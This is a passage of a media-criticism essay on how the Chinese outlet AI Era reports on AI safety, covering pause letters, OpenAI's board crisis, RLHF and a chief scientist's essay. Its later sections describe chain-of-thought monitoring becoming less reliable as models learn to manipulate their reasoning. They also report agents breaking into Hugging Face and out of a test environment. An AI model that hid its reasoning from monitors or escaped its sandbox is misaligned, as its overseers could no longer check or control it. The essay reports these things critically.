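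| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Develop tools for pacing automated AI research |

The March 2023 letter also called for new regulators, liability rules and more public money for safety research, Fortune (2023) reported. No leading company paused. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but two months later he signed the extinction statement, which did not call for one. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had signed too. The statement was a single sentence that committed nobody to any specific action, which made it easier for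 competitors to agree on.

The October 2025 demand was the strongest of the four. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including religious leaders, politicians from the left and right, and five Nobel laureates. But this public support does not mean that the companies that would have to stop have agreed to do so. In *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, The Decoder judged that the 2023 letter had not affected the industry's pace.

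Chinese scepticism about such letters goes back to the first one. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for technology entrepreneurs, published *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？是个好问题，但更像一场行为艺术* (2023) ("A thousand people call for a halt to AI research? A good question, but more like performance art") on 29 March, while the number of signatures was still changing. It agreed that AI safety deserved attention but thought a six-month halt was naive, and pointed out that OpenAI was opening GPT-4 to more developers at the time.

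Its reporters also tested the signature form with an invented name. The website accepted it, although they couldn't tell whether anyone would check it later. A screenshot showed Altman as a signer, but his name was no longer on the list. Elon Musk, who had signed, was planning his own AI laboratory and stood to gain if OpenAI stopped.

The organisers of the 2026 statement avoided the problem with signatures by requiring a company email address or proof of employment. But critics still distrusted the motives behind it, suspecting that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stay ahead of open-weight models. In 2023 they had suspected that Musk wanted to catch up with OpenAI.

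Xi Xiaoyao Tech contrasted the two letters differently, saying that outsiders told the industry to stop in 2023 and insiders asked the government to step in three years later. This is broadly right but oversimplified, since Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped found the Future of Life Institute, signed both.

### Bengio as a credential, LeCun as a competitor

Bengio's name was first on the list of signers Founder Park examined in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, refused to sign because he disagreed with the letter's premise. Founder Park tried to work out why. LeCun was then the public face of AI research at Meta, which was taking part in the "arms race" the letter deplored, and he thought language models were like students who memorise material without understanding the world it describes. If he is right, today's models are much further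 from superintelligence than the signers feared.

AI Era mentions both men in an article of 23 September 2026, *00后华人天才少女、Bengio高徒，从DeepMind转会OpenAI！* ("Chinese prodigy born after 2000, star student of Bengio, transfers from DeepMind to OpenAI!"). The article is about the researcher Bonnie Li. AI Era introduces Bengio as a Turing Award winner and one of the three giants of deep learning, and does not mention his warnings in that passage. The headline's "star student" overstates the connection, because by AI Era's own account, Li worked with Bengio at his Montreal laboratory when she was 17 and then studied under another scientist, Joelle Pineau, at McGill University.

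A story about a job move doesn't need to explain Bengio's views on extinction, so the omission is weak evidence about how AI Era treats his arguments elsewhere. It is no evidence about how AI Era treats Hinton or Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

In the article, AI Era lists GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into networks, which had reached OpenAI's "Critical" warning level, next to its ability to handle very long texts, as though both were selling points. It quotes Li saying she felt AGI for the first time and couldn't sleep afterwards, and treats this as a sign of how far OpenAI's research has come.

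AI Era covers LeCun's disagreement as business news. It reports that his new company, AMI Labs, has raised a billion dollars on the bet that only an AI that understands physical space and time can be generally intelligent, but doesn't mention that this bet is also an argument against the idea that language models will soon be superintelligent. In the same article, though, it acknowledges that forecasts by academics and prediction markets still put AGI in the 2030s or later, which is hard to reconcile with its own forecast of 2027.

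## How AI Era reports on OpenAI and alignment research, and complaints of hype

Most of the AI Era articles described so far covered OpenAI news. The company's board crisis in November 2023 was difficult for any outlet that publishes quickly, because the facts came out slowly. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless he came back. On 21 November he and the company agreed on his return, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (2023).

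AI Era's older WeChat articles are hard to find, which makes it hard to reconstruct the outlet's daily coverage or tell which explanation of the dismissal it preferred. Chinese outlets relied on reporting by American journalists, who offered three explanations: a dispute over safety, a power struggle and a secret breakthrough.

The first two overlapped. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps* quotes Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who described a struggle between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared AI could threaten humanity's existence. The New York Times reported that Ilya Sutskever, a founder and board member, thought Altman paid too little attention to the danger.

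The third explanation was Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), an algorithm that could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems it had not seen in training. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about it in a letter. But Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one, as The Decoder pointed out. The story spread anyway, including to Fortune, where Hetzner (2023) covered it in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. The headline placed the warning just before Altman's removal, so despite the word "reportedly", readers could easily conclude that the warning had caused the removal.

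Later evidence supports a fourth explanation, a loss of trust. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and reported in March 2024 that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Gerut (2024) covered the findings in Fortune's Chinese edition, in *萨姆·奥尔特曼证实重回OpenAI董事会* ("Sam Altman confirmed to return to OpenAI's board"), and noted that the published summary didn't explain why trust had broken down.

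*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account based on Keach Hagey's book, gives some of the reasons. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to find that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. Safety mattered, then, mainly because the directors doubted what Altman told them about it. The Q* explanation has the least support of the three.

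### Alignment research and its Chinese terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped to turn language models into usable assistants. It has three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this many thousands of times.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent.
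3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, because otherwise it can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

The reward model learns what people prefer, which isn't always what is true or good for them. The method also depends on people being able to tell which answer is better, and they may not be able to with a superintelligent system's work.

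OpenAI started its superalignment project to solve this second problem. In July 2023 it gave a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, test it thoroughly, and have it do much of the remaining alignment work. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever and a close colleague left within hours of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

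Binance (2024) carried an English version of a report by Odaily, a Chinese cryptocurrency outlet, on the team's end. It describes the promise as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power but omits the words "secured by then". The omission matters because a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 would have become a much smaller share of its total as the company bought more chips.

The standard Chinese names for RLHF and superalignment are literal translations. RLHF is 基于人类反馈的强化学习, "reinforcement learning based on human feedback". The word for reinforcement (强化) also means to strengthen or intensify, so a newcomer may not realise it refers to learning from rewards. Superalignment is 超级对齐, which, like the English word, could mean an especially good kind of alignment rather than the alignment of superintelligence.

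The Chinese term for alignment is 对齐, literally "to line up", which Chinese office workers also use for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. AI Era's article about Bonnie Li's move to OpenAI quoted her as saying she was honoured to work on "aligned superintelligence" (对齐的超级智能). The translation is accurate, but the article didn't explain what would make a superintelligence aligned, so readers who knew only the office meaning could think of a system that cooperates smoothly.

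In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to achieve the goal it is given, from value alignment, where it holds to broad principles even when the situation is unfamiliar or its instructions are unclear. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show why he thinks value alignment is harder. They kept to a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that violated the spirit of their training. Developers had taught them good behaviour in some settings, but it didn't carry over to this one.

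### Two OpenAI texts, as AI Era summarised them

Pachocki's essay and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 6 September 2026, and AI Era summarised them in two articles the next evening. Fortune's AI editor covered the same pair a day later in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The Fortune article is a useful comparison because a mistake that both outlets made probably has little to do with AI Era's style or with translation.

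| Subject | OpenAI's texts | AI Era | Kahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by agents | 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 "days and nights", then 3.1 days without rest | More than three days of "research output" |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Reliance on it is "progressively diminishing" | It is "failing" (正在失效) | It is "losing its efficacy" |
| Breaking in and out of computer systems | Models are "becoming superhuman" | The ability to escape "has reached" a superhuman level | Models "already have" superhuman abilities |

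The first row contains the clearest error. OpenAI added up how long all its research agents ran and divided the total into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculated that 3.1 such days are 24.8 hours of running time, spread over agents that often work in parallel. AI Era's launch article reported the figure as 3.1 days and nights (昼夜), which would be about 74 hours, or three times as much. Its second article, published less than three hours later, dropped the word "nights" but still described the agents as running without rest.

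The launch article makes a bigger mistake when it describes an alien civilisation improving itself at 3.1 times speed. The figure measures running time, which is neither speed nor output, so Kahn's phrase "research output" is also wrong. An agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. OpenAI warned in its report that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such figures.

If agents took over half of all research work and did it 3.1 times as fast, while people did the rest at the old speed, the whole process would speed up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/3.1), or about 1.5. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the overall speed. OpenAI does not publish the share of work that agents can take over, but it reports that high-level planning makes up very little of what they produce. It also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least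 one human intervention.

AI Era got other figures from the report roughly right. Researchers at the 90th percentile of agent use do run up more than $7,000 a day in usage, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may differ from its own costs. AI Era called them the "top" (顶尖) researchers, but OpenAI had ranked them by how much they used agents, not by ability. In counting staff who had four or more agents running at once, OpenAI also included agents that other agents had started, so a person in that group may have launched only one.

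AI Era's word "failing" is about as strong as Kahn's wording on monitoring, and both are close to what Pachocki meant. Reasoning models write out their thoughts, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI rewards the result but tries not to reward or punish the thoughts, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide a bad plan. People or other AI systems can then read the thoughts and look for trouble.

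Pachocki gives three reasons why this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, they can do more without writing out any reasoning.

AI Era reported Pachocki's second reason but added that machines had learned to conceal their thinking, which goes further than he did. It left out his view that these problems are "not necessarily insurmountable" and his hope of combining the method with monitors that look directly inside the network. It also left out his judgement that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the previous model, so readers of the summary could assume that a model that is harder to monitor must also behave worse. Later in the article, AI Era wrote more carefully that Astra was harder to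 monitor than its predecessor.

Pachocki wrote that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, while AI Era and Kahn both wrote that they already are. The difference is small in practice, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that summer. But AI Era mentioned only breaking out, while Pachocki was at least as concerned about models breaking in. He argued that people have a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems.

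Some of AI Era's wording also makes the essay sound more frightening. Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed", meaning that developers repeat a simple training step on an enormous scale and get a system they can't fully describe. AI Era wrote that this intelligence is undergoing "wild growth" (野蛮生长), a phrase Chinese business writers use for industries expanding without rules. This turns a description of how developers make AI into a claim that it is out of control. The launch article is closer to the original, describing a mind formed by "feeding" it huge amounts of data.

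The most important thing lost in AI Era's account is Pachocki's advice. He expects and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and he asks governments to make international coordination a top priority. AI Era reduced this to a line saying that all humanity must urgently be prudent. Kahn reported the proposals in detail and noticed a tension in the essay, since Pachocki's best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. AI Era captured that tension with an image of a driver with the left foot on the accelerator and the right foot on the brake.

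Neither summary included OpenAI's evidence on how well restricting particular models works, which anyone who wants to slow AI down this way would need to know. In August the company restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training runs OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed, so total use hardly changed.

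### Complaints about hype, and the defence

Criticism of AI Era from named people is hard to find. The best-known jibe is an anonymous joke among Chinese researchers that the three top venues in their field are AI Era, Synced and QbitAI. A top venue is normally a conference such as NeurIPS, which publishes papers only after peer review. The joke implies that an article in one of the three outlets can help a researcher's career more than a good review. It mocks researchers who want publicity at least as much as the outlets that provide it, and it doesn't show that any article is wrong.

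A more serious complaint concerns AI journalism in general. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* that industry sources tend to lead coverage and that journalists often take their claims about present and future technology at face value. Nielsen wasn't writing about China, but the description fits AI Era's launch article well. The outlet reported there that Altman had announced the birth of AGI inside OpenAI by the end of the year and that Greg Brockman had declared the AGI era open, and it concluded that AGI already had its crown.

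Sixteen days later, in the article about Li, AI Era reported the same executives' claims more carefully. It wrote that Altman expected to have a system he would be willing to define as AGI, which makes clear that the definition is his own. It quoted Brockman saying that this was "perhaps" the moment of AGI's creation. The outlet's writers can evidently report such claims precisely, so the exaggeration in the launch article was probably a stylistic choice for a celebration rather than a misunderstanding.

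"Breaking" (突发), "blockbuster" (重磅) and "just now" (刚刚) are common in Chinese technology headlines, and readers often complain about them, along with "shocking" (震惊). AI Era uses the first two as names for its own types of story. At 20:49 on 7 September, it wrote that Pachocki had "just now" made his confession to the world. At 23:34 it dated the same essay to the early hours of that morning, so the essay was already more than half a day old at the time of the first report. The false urgency did little harm here, but readers who see it every day can't tell which news is urgent.

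In AI Era's defence, its first summary came out about 22 hours before Kahn's article, during a holiday weekend in the United States. People who don't read English learned on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist was worried about monitoring, and many of them would probably never have opened a long essay on the company's website. Dramatic language may also have brought in readers whom a sober summary would have missed. AI Era did get the warning across, but this defence is weaker for its handling of the proposals, which would have taken only two or three more sentences.

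AI Era does not answer a particular critic in any of these articles, but its launch article comes close to a general reply. The outlet wrote that 24 hours are enough to show how hot a story is but that judging its historical importance takes longer, and it offered its own longer articles for that purpose. It also promised that an algorithm will check the news, yet boasted on the same page that the feed has not one second of delay and that whatever the machine captures is the first draft of history. These claims are hard to reconcile because checking a story takes time, so readers have reason to treat the feed as unverified.

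AI Era could easily remedy this by printing the web addresses of its sources. It did so in the article about Li, for her posts, her publication record and a Fortune report on staff leaving DeepMind. It printed none with its summaries of OpenAI's two texts. If it had, a reader with some English could have found the eight-hour workday in the originals in a few minutes.
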